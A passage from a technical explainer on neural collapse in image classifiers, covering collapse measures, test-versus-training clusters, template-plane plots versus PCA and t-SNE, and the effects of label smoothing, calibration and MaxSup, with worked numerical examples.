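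Training ran for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops). The terminal phase of training starts when the network stops making errors on the training data. In practice, the start was set at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

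All the measures moved towards collapse as training went on, and within-class variation kept shrinking well after the training errors had gone.

How far the first measure shrank depended on the data. According to a review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), it fell to about 0.01 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 but only to about 1 for a ResNet on ImageNet. At 1, the spread inside classes is on average as large as the spread of the class means in the directions that separate them. The ImageNet clusters were therefore still far from being points, and the study shows a trend toward tighter clusters there more than a collapse.

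Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, by a median of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet lost 2.7 points. These results probably look better than they should, because the networks were selected by their final test error, which favours runs that ended well.

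### Why one low number is not enough

Alqithami points out that a ratio of within-class to between-class spread does not measure the angles between class means, the direction of the templates, or whether the classifier's decisions follow the nearest class mean. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the activations have collapsed onto a regular simplex and the final linear layer separates them with the widest possible margin, the templates must line up with the class means and the decisions must follow the nearest mean. But the final layer of a real network need not have the widest margin.

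A network's clusters can apparently be tight and symmetrical while its templates are out of line with the class means. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found such networks in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, which covers about 3,900 training runs on small image networks. One network trained with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, ended with a within-class variation of 0.01 and the lowest score of all the optimisers on the simplex measure. Its templates were still clearly out of line with the means, with a misalignment of 0.49 against 0.13 for a network trained with stochastic gradient descent.

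They also propose an extra check, NC0, which tests whether the sum of all the templates goes to zero. Centred class means always add up to zero, so templates proportional to them must too. The squared length of the sum, divided by K, was 8.09 for the AdamW network and 0.00002 for the other. A sum that doesn't shrink rules out full collapse even when the other measures look good, but a sum of zero doesn't prove collapse, because templates can add up to zero without forming a simplex.

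The fourth measure is the least informative. Zhao and colleagues found it close to zero whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other measures' values, and left it out of their main results.

A network can pass every check and still have structure that the measures don't capture. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with squared loss on four image datasets and saw the usual collapse, with within-class variation on CIFAR-10 falling from 21.3 to 0.034. They then split each class's examples into two halves and computed the correlations between hidden units in each half. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the two sets of correlations ended about 60 times as large as before training. Correlations ignore the size of the variation, so the clusters could shrink while the pattern of variation left inside them became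 less consistent. Part of the effect probably comes from ReLU units that output zero for whole classes, though it persisted after a correction for them.

### Choices that change the reading

Papers use the same name for different formulas. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) drops the pseudo-inverse and divides the trace of S_W by the trace of S_B. In the worked example, this gives 1/14, or 0.071, instead of 0.042. With the third coordinate, it rises to 7.2, while the pseudo-inverse version stays at 0.042.

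The choice of measure can also change how large an effect looks. For the ImageNet networks of Kornblith and colleagues, the pseudo-inverse measure was 21.2 with hard targets and 9.0 with smoothed ones, a drop of more than half. R² rose from 0.349 to 0.420 with smoothing, so the variance ratio of the length-scaled activations fell by only about a quarter, from 1.87 to 1.38. The pseudo-inverse divides by a small number in directions where the class means barely differ, so a little spread or rounding error in such a direction can dominate the total.

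All the measures above stay the same if we multiply every activation by 10. This matters because the logits don't fix the separate lengths of activations and templates, so raw distances between activations mean little when compared across networks. Koromilas and colleagues measure alignment as the average squared distance between an activation and its class's template, which works because their method puts both on a sphere of fixed radius. In an ordinary network, this distance would penalize activations such as the earlier h = 4w_1, which point in exactly the right direction.

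Scaling during training also affects how tight the clusters become. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that scale activations and templates to length 1 and multiply their cosines by a fixed factor before the softmax. With a factor of 64, every network reached 100% training accuracy, but its clusters were looser and less well separated than at moderate factors. This happens because the loss is already small when the correct template's cosine is only slightly higher than the others. A lead of 0.1 becomes 6.4 after scaling, which with ten classes gives a loss of about 0.015. Further training then does little to tighten the clusters, so they need to be measured even when training accuracy is perfect.

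There is no agreed value below which a network counts as collapsed. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each measure with its value before training. In one of their networks, trained on Fashion-MNIST with stochastic gradient descent, within-class variation fell 99.3% to 0.05, while the simplex measure fell only 63% to 0.29. The smallest values they saw for the simplex and alignment measures were around 0.1, so a single threshold would not suit every measure.

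The measured spread can also depend on whether the images are plain or cropped, because a network trained with random crops has rarely seen the plain version of a training image. It makes sense to use plain training images and to report that choice. Training with augmentation doesn't necessarily loosen the clusters, though. In experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, a stronger augmentation method raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while R² barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.353.

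Small samples make clusters look tighter than they are. A class with a single example has no measured spread, and with n examples the measured variance is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. This bias is negligible with 5,000 images per class but not with ten.

### Training data and test data

Do the clusters also stay tight for images that the network has not seen? Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that they do. Their measure compares two classes at a time:

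V = (variance of class i + variance of class j) / (2 × squared distance between their means)

The variance of a class is the average squared distance of its activations from the class mean. In the worked example, V averages 0.024 over the three pairs of classes. When the class means form a regular simplex, V equals the trace ratio multiplied by (K − 1)/(2K), which is about half the trace ratio when there are many classes.

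They prove that V on new examples is at most (V on the training examples + B)(1 + A)². A and B typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples per class, provided the class means stay well apart. In experiments on several image datasets, V fell during training on both training and test images. It also fell on classes the network had never seen, though usually by less.

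Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish two kinds of test collapse that could occur when training continues indefinitely on a fixed training set. In the strong kind, every test activation lands on the point for its most probable class. They consider this impossible in practice, because it would make even a network trained on ten images as accurate as any classifier can be. In the weak kind, every test activation lands on one of K points, where K is the number of classes, but it may be the wrong point.

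One study trained networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, then measured the trace ratio on training and test images. To measure the weak kind of collapse, it replaced the class means with the centres that a clustering algorithm found in the test activations. The training ratio fell to nearly zero in many but not all settings, while the test ratio levelled off well above the training ratio in every setting. When the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test clusters became tighter and the training clusters looser.

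Classification errors account for part of the gap on test data. Suppose a ten-class network has a test error of 10.6%, as the ResNet on CIFAR-10 did in the 480-network study, and every test activation lands exactly on a vertex of a regular simplex, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. The errors pull each class's test mean towards the centre, to 0.883 of its full length. The between-class variance is then 0.883², or 0.779 of the squared radius, and the within-class variance is the remaining 0.221. Their ratio is 0.28, so the strong measure cannot reach zero while the network makes errors. Errors don't explain the whole gap, though, because the weak measure, which doesn't penalise them, also levelled off above zero.

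Galanti and colleagues show that test clusters get tighter during training and that the gap to the training clusters closes as the training set grows. Hui and colleagues show that with a fixed training set the test clusters stop shrinking. These results can both be true, so the papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hui and colleagues say that the earlier result does not meet their definition because it relies on a growing number of examples. Their own result is the relevant one for a particular trained network, so we can't infer how tight its test clusters are from a low value on training data.

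This also fits Papyan and colleagues' finding that the classifier comes to assign test examples to the class with the nearest training mean. A test activation can be far from every mean and still get the same label from the classifier and the nearest-mean rule.

Tight test clusters also wouldn't prove that a network is accurate. Hui and colleagues describe adding layers that replace h with a list of K numbers, 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. The new network has perfect weak collapse and makes the same mistakes as the old one.

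Later results support treating cluster collapse and held-out accuracy as separate questions. Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam, which includes weight decay in the gradient, while keeping total weight decay constant. Most of the collapse measures improved steadily, but accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. The experiment used handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, so it may understate any link between collapse and accuracy.

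The class-based measures require labels, but a network in use usually receives images without them. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) therefore extends the alignment measure to single examples, and uses it to study why networks misclassify images that differ from their training data. Without labels, this score can show that an activation is close to some class's template, but not that the class is correct.

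## Drawing the clusters on a plane

A scatter plot can show the shape of a particular cluster and which classes lie close together, details that are lost when the measures of collapse reduce thousands of activation vectors to a few numbers. But a plot has two dimensions and the last hidden layer often has 2,048, so the result depends on which two directions we choose. Müller and colleagues pick three classes and project the activations onto the template plane, the plane through those classes' templates in the final linear layer.

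### How to draw the plot

1. Pick three classes a, b and c, and look up their templates.
2. Subtract w_a from the other two templates. The differences w_b − w_a and w_c − w_a are two directions that lie in the plane.
3. Scale the first difference to length 1 and call it u_1. Remove from the second difference its component along u_1, scale the rest to length 1 and call it u_2.
4. Collect the activations of images from the three classes. Subtract the average of the three templates from each, and take the dot products with u_1 and u_2. These are the coordinates of the points.
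5. Project the three templates in the same way and mark them on the plot.
6. Draw training and validation images in separate panels, with the same u_1 and u_2, the same limits, and one unit equally long on both axes.

In Python, with one template per row of `W` and one activation per row of `H`, the projection takes four lines:

```
T = W[[a, b, c]]
D = np.stack([T[1] - T[0], T[2] - T[0]], axis=1)
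B, _ = np.linalg.qr(D)
xy = (H - T.mean(axis=0)) @ B
```

The `qr` function does step 3. It may flip the sign of a direction, which mirrors the plot but changes no distances.

### What the plane keeps

The difference between the logits of classes a and b is

z_a − z_b = h·(w_a − w_b) + (b_a − b_b)

For any two of the three classes, a and b, the vector w_a − w_b is parallel to the plane, so movement at right angles to the plane doesn't change the logit differences among the three classes. The plot therefore keeps everything that determines these differences except the biases. If the three templates don't lie on one line, the plot keeps nothing else, because any movement within the plane changes at least one of the differences.

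Moving a point on the plot one unit in the direction from w_b to w_a raises z_a − z_b by |w_a − w_b|. In a symmetrical network with lead m, z_a − z_b goes from −m at the cluster of class b to m at the cluster of class a, so the two clusters should be 2m/|w_a − w_b| apart. With ten classes and label smoothing of α = 0.1, the best lead is 4.51, so the distance should be 9.02/|w_a − w_b|. Comparing this with the distance on the plot is a quick way to check whether training has reached the smoothed target.

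The border between classes a and b, where their logits tie, is a straight line at right angles to the side that joins their templates. A difference between their biases shifts this line by |b_a − b_b|/|w_a − w_b| without turning it. Drawing the three borders, which always meet in one point, keeps readers from assuming that the model always predicts the class with the nearest template.

Another way to include the biases is to append a 1 to every activation and b_k to every template, as Müller and colleagues do in their formulas. The dot product of the longer vectors is the full logit, so a plane through the longer templates preserves the logit differences exactly.

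### What the published code does

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, print code for the projection and credit the method to Müller and colleagues, but their code differs slightly from that method. It applies `qr` to the three templates instead of their differences. This gives a three-dimensional space through the origin, which contains the directions of the template plane and one more, along which all three logits rise or fall together. The code then reduces the three dimensions to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of largest variance. It does not append the biases.

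If the three clusters are tight and equally far apart, PCA picks the template plane and the two methods agree. They can disagree when two of the classes are similar. Suppose the templates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the clusters are centred on (5, 4, 0), (4, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 9). Suppose also that the examples in each cluster vary only along the direction (1, 1, 1), with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is 1 along that direction but only 1/3 along the direction that separates the first two clusters. PCA keeps the (1, 1, 1) direction and drops the separating one, so the first two clusters overlap even though the network tells them apart. On the template plane, their centres are 1.41 apart.

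PCA also centres the data and chooses its axes from the points it receives. Running the code once on training images and once on validation images gives two plots with different origins and axes, which we can't compare directly. A basis computed from the template differences avoids both problems.

### A fourth class in the middle

The template plane leaves out every class except the three we chose. For example, suppose a network has four classes, zero biases and the templates w_1 = (1, 1, 1), w_2 = (1, −1, −1), w_3 = (−1, 1, −1) and w_4 = (−1, −1, 1), which point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The plane through the first three templates is perpendicular to w_4. The steps above place w_1 at (−1.41, −0.82), w_2 at (1.41, −0.82) and w_3 at (0, 1.63), forming an equilateral triangle centred on (0, 0).

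| Activation h | Logits | Highest probability | Total probability of classes 1–3 | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2w_1 = (2, 2, 2) | 6, −2, −2, −2 | 0.999 for class 1 | 0.9997 | (−2.83, −1.63) |
| 2w_4 = (−2, −2, 2) | −2, −2, −2, 6 | 0.999 for class 4 | 0.001 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 for every class | 0.75 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0.33 for each of classes 1–3 | 0.994 | (0, 0) |

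The last three activations appear at the same point on the plot, so they all look like uncertain predictions. One corresponds to a confident prediction of class 4, one to no preference for any class, and one to a tie between the three plotted classes.

The same happens in any regular simplex, because the template of a fourth class is at right angles to the difference between any two others. In a collapsed classifier with 1,000 classes, the clusters of the other 997 classes would all land in the middle of the triangle. Plots usually include only images of the three chosen classes, so these clusters don't appear. But an image of a chosen class still lands in the middle if the network confidently assigns it to a class outside the three. Colouring each point by the total probability of the three plotted classes makes these misclassified images visible.

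### The 2019 figures

Müller and colleagues drew these plots for three image networks. In each row of their main figure, the first two panels show training and validation images for a network trained with hard targets, and the last two show the same for a network trained with α = 0.1. The two CIFAR rows use 100 images per class.

| Network and dataset | Classes | Accuracy, hard targets | Accuracy, α = 0.1 |
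|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | airplane, automobile, bird | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | beaver, dolphin, otter | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | tench (a fish), meerkat, cleaver | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | toy poodle, miniature poodle, tench | 80.9% | 80.9% |

In the AlexNet row, hard targets gave distinct but broad clusters. Smoothed targets gave much tighter clusters, arranged in a regular triangle that was harder to make out with hard targets. The ResNet-56 row had the same pattern, but the hard-target points were also much further out. Müller and colleagues connect this larger scale with over-confidence, since smoothing limits how far apart two logits can be.

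On validation images, one of the tight ResNet-56 clusters spread towards the centre. Müller and colleagues interpret this as the full range of the network's confidence. That is probably part of the explanation, but the network also misclassified more than a quarter of the validation images, and those it confidently assigns to one of the 97 classes outside the plot land at the centre too. We therefore can't tell from the spread alone how much of it is due to uncertainty.

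The most informative row shows two poodle classes and tench. With hard targets, the poodle classes formed neighbouring clusters that spread evenly in all directions, with a gradual transition between them and tench. With smoothed targets, the poodle images lay along an arc opposite tench.

A short calculation gives the same arc. Suppose that, for every poodle image, the network gives tench its target probability of 0.0001 and splits 0.9002 between the two poodle classes, in proportions that vary by image. For an obvious toy poodle, the toy poodle logit is 9.1 above the other two. For an image halfway between the classes, both poodle logits are 8.4 above tench's. If the distance between templates is 1, the obvious toy poodles are 18.2 from the tench cluster and the halfway images are 20.2 from it. The poodle images therefore trace a curve around tench at a nearly constant distance. Hard targets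 don't fix the probability of tench, so poodle images can lie at any distance from the tench cluster.

Müller and colleagues conclude that smoothing nearly erases the information about how much a given poodle resembles a tench, but supporting this takes measurements as well as pictures. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reproduced the plot with a ResNet-50 and the same three classes. Their plot looked similar, but they pointed out that smoothing had moved the two poodle clusters further apart. Chandrasegaran and colleagues saw the same effect with miniature poodles, standard poodles and submarines, and with two species of shrike and an albatross.

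These two readings are compatible. For an image of a toy poodle, the smoothed target gives miniature poodle and tench the same probability. Matching this target pushes the poodle classes as far from each other as they are from tench, and makes every toy poodle equally unlike a tench. Because the plot is only qualitative, Shen and colleagues also compute one minus the average variance of the predicted probabilities within each class, across all the classes.

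### Principal components, the Grand Tour and t-SNE

The template plane works well when we already know which three classes to look at. Other methods choose the view differently.

| Method | How it chooses the view | What it keeps | What it loses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template plane | From the templates of three classes | Logit differences among the three | All other classes, and spread that doesn't affect the three |
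| PCA | Directions of largest variance | Position along those directions | Most of the separation when there are many similar-sized clusters |
| Grand Tour | An animated sequence of rotations | Every linear view, one after another | No single picture to print or compare |
| t-SNE | Optimises the position of every point | Which points are close neighbours | Cluster sizes, distances and arrangement |

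PCA is poorly suited to the geometry of collapse. If K clusters of equal size form a regular simplex, the variance between them is the same in all K − 1 directions, so the first two components contain only 2/(K − 1) of it, or 22% for ten classes and 0.2% for 1,000. Small irregularities then determine which two directions PCA picks. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, describe the same problem in a ten-class network's output probabilities, where the first two components were hardly more useful than the third.

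In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) used PCA to plot the classes in a CIFAR-10 network. When they computed the components from all ten classes, the planes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped heavily. Computing the components from those four classes alone gave a clearer view. The clusters in that view were long ellipsoids pointing away from a common centre, rather than the round ones Hoyt and Owen had expected from neural collapse. PCA is still useful because it gives the same result every time and lets us project validation images onto components computed from training images.

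The Grand Tour smoothly rotates the data in all its dimensions and shows a two-dimensional projection at each moment, so that over time the viewer sees the data from every angle. Each frame is a linear projection, so if only a few points move in activation space, only those points move on the screen. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used this to follow a network as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. It learned the digit 1 only after 14 passes through the data and the digit 7 after 21, and both changes were easy to see in a linear view. In t-SNE plots of the same training run, all the points moved from one pass to the next, which hid the changes.

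They also let the user drag each class's corner anywhere on the screen. With the corners for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots pulled into a triangle, most points lay near its edges, so the network usually split its prediction between only two of the three. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the whole triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. This reading works only if the corners of the other classes are outside the triangle, and on an exact template plane they would be in the middle of it.

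t-SNE works in a different way. For every point it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities of being a neighbour, using a bell curve whose width it adjusts to the local density. It then moves the points around on the page until similar probabilities, computed from the distances on the page, match the originals as well as possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count.

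Because the width adapts to each point, the size of a cluster on the page doesn't show how spread out the cluster really is. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they come out about the same size. It also plots three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed these relative distances correctly, but with 200 points per cluster none of the perplexities tried did.

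t-SNE is unsuitable for the main question here, whether one network's clusters are tighter than another's, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves its result unchanged. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows this. t-SNE computes the probability that point j is a neighbour of point i as e^(−D_ij/2σ²) divided by the sum of the same term over all points other than i, where D_ij is the squared distance between i and j and σ is the width of the Gaussian around i. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

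Suppose the squared distance is 2 between examples of the same class and 200 between examples of different classes. Examples of different classes are then ten times as far apart as examples of the same class. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances gives 1,002 and 1,200, which makes examples of different classes only about 9% further apart. t-SNE still draws the same picture. Independent spread along many unread directions has roughly this effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Two networks with very different R² can therefore have nearly identical t-SNE plots.

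The arrangement of the clusters is no more reliable. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different t-SNE plots depending on the changes. A collapsed network's templates or class means are also almost equally far apart, so t-SNE is an unreliable way to find out which of its classes resemble each other.

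t-SNE remains useful for finding groups when nobody knows what to look for. Earlier proofs that Bergam and colleagues cite show that it keeps round, well-separated clusters apart. A plot with one clean island per class suggests that neighbours mostly share a class, which a classifier with perfect training accuracy would lead us to expect anyway.

### Misreadings and how to check for them

**The chosen classes may not be typical.** ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow about 166 million choices of three. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a variant of label smoothing that penalises the highest logit instead of the correct one, and they compare the two methods on template planes. They picked classes that look alike, classes that the network trained with ordinary smoothing often confuses, and classes that the MaxSup network confuses. Stating these criteria helps, but the plots still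 show special cases. A simple check is to choose several triples at random before looking at any plot, and also to report R² for all the classes.

The choice of images also affects the plot. Zhou and colleagues sampled 80 images per class, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues sampled 150. If 1% of a class's images are far from its cluster, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. Plotting every image as a small transparent dot avoids this.

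**The axes may distort the shape.** Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the panel, which turns round clusters into ellipses and hides a change of scale between panels. Axes that aren't at right angles in activation space also distort the shape. In the earlier three-class example, each template is 1.73 from the other two, but plotting logit 1 against logit 2 puts them at (1, −0.5), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), a right-angled triangle with sides of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.12. Hoyt and Owen avoid this in their animated views by making the directions perpendicular first. Marking the templates on the plot is a good check, because three templates of equal length at equal angles must form an equilateral triangle.

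Even with equal axes, the scales of two networks' plots aren't directly comparable, because longer activations with shorter templates can produce the same logits. Multiplying the coordinates by the distance between the templates puts the plots in units of logits, which can be compared. The change of scale in the ResNet-56 row would be better evidence of over-confidence if it were plotted in those units.

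**Tight dots may hide inner structure.** A template plane in a 2,048-dimensional space leaves out 2,046 dimensions, so a cluster that looks like a point can still be wide. Zhou and colleagues measured the average cosine distance within classes for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. On training images it was 0.311 with hard targets and 0.263 with smoothed ones, a reduction of only about 15%, much less than plots of three classes would suggest. (The networks in their plots are of a different design, DeiT-Small, so these numbers can't confirm the plots themselves.)

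Hoyt and Owen found hidden structure in Fashion-MNIST's "bag" class, which contains purses with a raised handle, and clutches and satchels without one. In t-SNE plots of a ResNet-50's layers, the two kinds formed separate clusters in the early layers but merged into one by the last layers. When they ranked the bags in the last block of layers along the direction in which the class varied most, the two ends still held clearly different kinds of bag. To look for such structure, we can plot one class on its own axes, colour the points by a known subtype, or inspect the images at both ends of the cluster.

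Tighter clusters don't necessarily mean better accuracy. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains the CIFAR-10 row of the 2019 figure by saying that tight clusters are easier to separate, "hence the better accuracy". But the accuracies of the two networks in that row differed by no more than the variation between runs. In the 2021 paper's own CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy was slightly above 92% both with and without label smoothing, even though smoothing cut the share of active units in the last hidden layer for a typical image from 46.9% to 27.5%. Printing the validation accuracy next to each panel is enough to prevent this misreading.

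## Choosing targets and training settings

The unconstrained features model predicts that hard and smoothed targets both produce a regular simplex, with each class merged to a point. Yet smoothed clusters look much tighter in the 2019 plots. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, with both kinds of target. STL-10 has larger photographs and only 500 labelled training images per class. Each network trained for 800 passes through the data, with stochastic gradient descent, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no data augmentation. The smoothed runs used α = 0.05.

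Networks trained with hard targets and with smoothed targets both moved towards collapse, but the smoothed ones moved faster and ended with less within-class variation, a more regular simplex and a lower test error. The alignment between templates and class means was about the same. At equal within-class variation, the smoothed network was closer to a simplex. This fits the averaging argument, because smoothed targets equalise the wrong-class logits directly, while hard targets need weight decay to do it.

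### Why smoothing speeds up collapse

Guo and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to a lower condition number, but for ten classes, s = 0.01 and α = 0.1, smoothing lowers it by only about 9%. The condition number is a ratio of curvatures, so it doesn't reflect their overall size, which changes much more. At the optimum, the smallest curvature of the loss with respect to the logits equals the probability of a single wrong class, (s + α)/K. In this example, it is 0.001 with hard targets and 0.011 with smoothed ones, 11 times as much. The templates are about 20% shorter with smoothing, which reduces the advantage, but the loss still pulls a stray activation back to its cluster about seven times as strongly. A higher learning rate could make up the difference with hard targets, but it would also have to suit every other layer. Smoothing also pulls back activations that favor the correct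 class by too wide a margin, which hard targets leave where they are.

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* supports this explanation with results from squared loss. A network with five hidden layers fitted the MNIST training digits perfectly after 10 passes, but its trace ratio (within-class over between-class variance) never fell below 0.076 in 600 passes of cross-entropy training with hard targets. In other runs, training switched to squared loss after 200 passes, and the ratio fell below 0.01 about 100 passes later. Squared loss, like smoothing, gives each logit a finite value to settle at. The average length of the activations shrank from about 27 early in training to about 1.1.

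Training length therefore matters a great deal with hard targets. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class variation over training runs of standard length, using ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four datasets. Networks trained in the usual way with hard targets are therefore likely to have loose clusters.

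### How much smoothing

Guo and colleagues also varied α between 0 and 1. Within-class variation, distance from a simplex, and test error all followed a U shape, high for very small and very large α and low in between. Performance was stable across a wide range, from about 0.02 to 0.8.

By the lead formula, the upper end depends on the number of classes. At α = 0.8, the best lead is 1.25 for ten classes and 3.26 for a hundred, so a network with more classes still has a clear gap to learn. As α approaches 1, the lead shrinks to zero and the small differences between clusters disappear in the noise of training. The best α also depends on the network as well as the dataset, since Müller and colleagues found that the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 kept improving up to α = 0.6, while smoothing slightly lowered the accuracy of the smaller AlexNet.

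Guo and colleagues suggest that smoothing improves accuracy because it favours the simplex shape over tightness, and that very tight clusters are a sign of overfitting. Smoothing changed both shape and tightness in their experiments, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

Label smoothing usually improves accuracy modestly. In ImageNet tests by Zhou and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.4% to 76.9% and that of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 71.4% to 71.6%. DeiT-Small, an image transformer, gained more, from 74.4% to 76.1%.

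### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. We sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 has a gap of 0.1.

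Networks trained with hard targets are often over-confident. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing every logit by the same number T, chosen on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident. The scaling doesn't change the activations or the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

The table combines results from Müller and colleagues (2019) and Guo and colleagues (2024). The last column is empty where the 2019 study gives no figure.

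| Task | Hard | Hard, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 (2019) | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 | |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 (2019) | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 | |
| English–German translation (2019) | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 | |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2024) | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 (2024) | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 (2024) | 0.105 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.021 |

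Smoothing gives lower error than unscaled hard targets in five of the six rows, but hard targets with temperature scaling have the lowest error in all six. One reason is that α fixes the confidence on training examples in advance, regardless of the accuracy on new ones, whereas temperature scaling fits the confidence to held-out data. On STL-10 the smoothed network's confidence was far too low, and the best T was 0.6, which sharpens the predictions.

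Guo and colleagues give another reason, based on the clusters. In a CIFAR-10 network, the activations of misclassified test images moved closer to the mean of the wrongly predicted class during training. The network became more confident in these mistakes, and its calibration error began to rise after 350 passes. They argue that tighter clusters make this problem worse, which would explain why the smoothed networks still do worse after scaling.

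Smoothing can have benefits beyond calibration. In the translation task, it improved BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, and temperature scaling of the hard-target network recovered only part of that gain. The smoothed network assigned lower probabilities to the correct words at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried, so the better translations didn't come from better probabilities.

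A network can also have a low calibration error even when its confidence is no help in finding its mistakes. For example, if a network is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, its calibration error is zero. This matters in selective classification, where a system declines to answer when its confidence is low. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found that smoothing made selective classification worse, and more so at higher α. With error limited to 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images.

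### MaxSup and the two parts of the smoothing loss

Zhou and colleagues trace the over-confident mistakes to the smoothing loss itself. This loss equals ordinary cross-entropy with a hard target plus a penalty:

penalty = α(z_correct − average of all K logits)

The penalty is the sum of (α/K)(z_correct − z_k) over the other classes. Zhou and colleagues split this sum into its positive and negative terms. Classes with lower logits than the correct one give positive terms, which restrain confidence. When the network makes a mistake, at least one class has a higher logit than the correct one and gives a negative term, so raising that wrong logit further lowers the penalty.

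Their remedy, MaxSup, replaces the correct logit in the penalty with the highest one:

penalty = α(z_max − average of all K logits)

MaxSup applies the same penalty as label smoothing when the network's prediction is correct, but when the prediction is wrong, it pushes down the logit of the wrongly predicted class instead of the correct one.

In an example with three classes and α = 0.1, an image's correct class has a logit of 2 and the wrong classes have logits of 4 and 0. To show the size of the effect, the table gives the slope of the whole loss with respect to the two highest logits. Training lowers a logit if its slope is positive and raises it if the slope is negative.

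| Loss | Slope, correct logit | Slope, highest logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target | −0.883 | 0.867 | 1.75 |
| Smoothed target | −0.816 | 0.833 | 1.65 |
| MaxSup | −0.916 | 0.933 | 1.85 |

All three losses correct the mistake, but smoothing weakens the correction by exactly α and MaxSup strengthens it by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues call the negative terms "error amplification", which overstates their effect, because the net push from the whole loss is always towards the correct class.

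Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately by training DeiT-Small on ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.21% with hard targets, 75.91% with smoothing, 75.98% with the restraining part alone and 76.12% with MaxSup. Removing the negative terms raised accuracy by 0.07 points, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Accuracy fell to 73.63% with only the negative terms, but that test gave them much more weight than smoothing does. Smoothing divides α by the number of classes, so each term has a weight of 0.0001 with 1,000 classes and α = 0.1. The test divided α by the number of logits above the correct one, which gives a weight of 0.1 if there is only one.

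The overall results are more convincing than this ablation. MaxSup had the highest ImageNet accuracy for all five networks, 0.4 to 0.8 points above smoothing. For ResNet-50, it reached 77.7%, compared with 76.9% for smoothing.

MaxSup also produced looser clusters than smoothing. On training images, the average cosine distance within a class was 0.293 with MaxSup and 0.263 with smoothing. MaxSup still had a higher R², 0.519 against 0.469, because its classes were further apart. Dividing the within-class distance by 1 − R² gives an average overall distance of about 0.61 for MaxSup and 0.50 for smoothing. High separation doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A penalty on the size of all the logits gave the highest R², 0.645, but its accuracy was 76.7%, slightly below smoothing.

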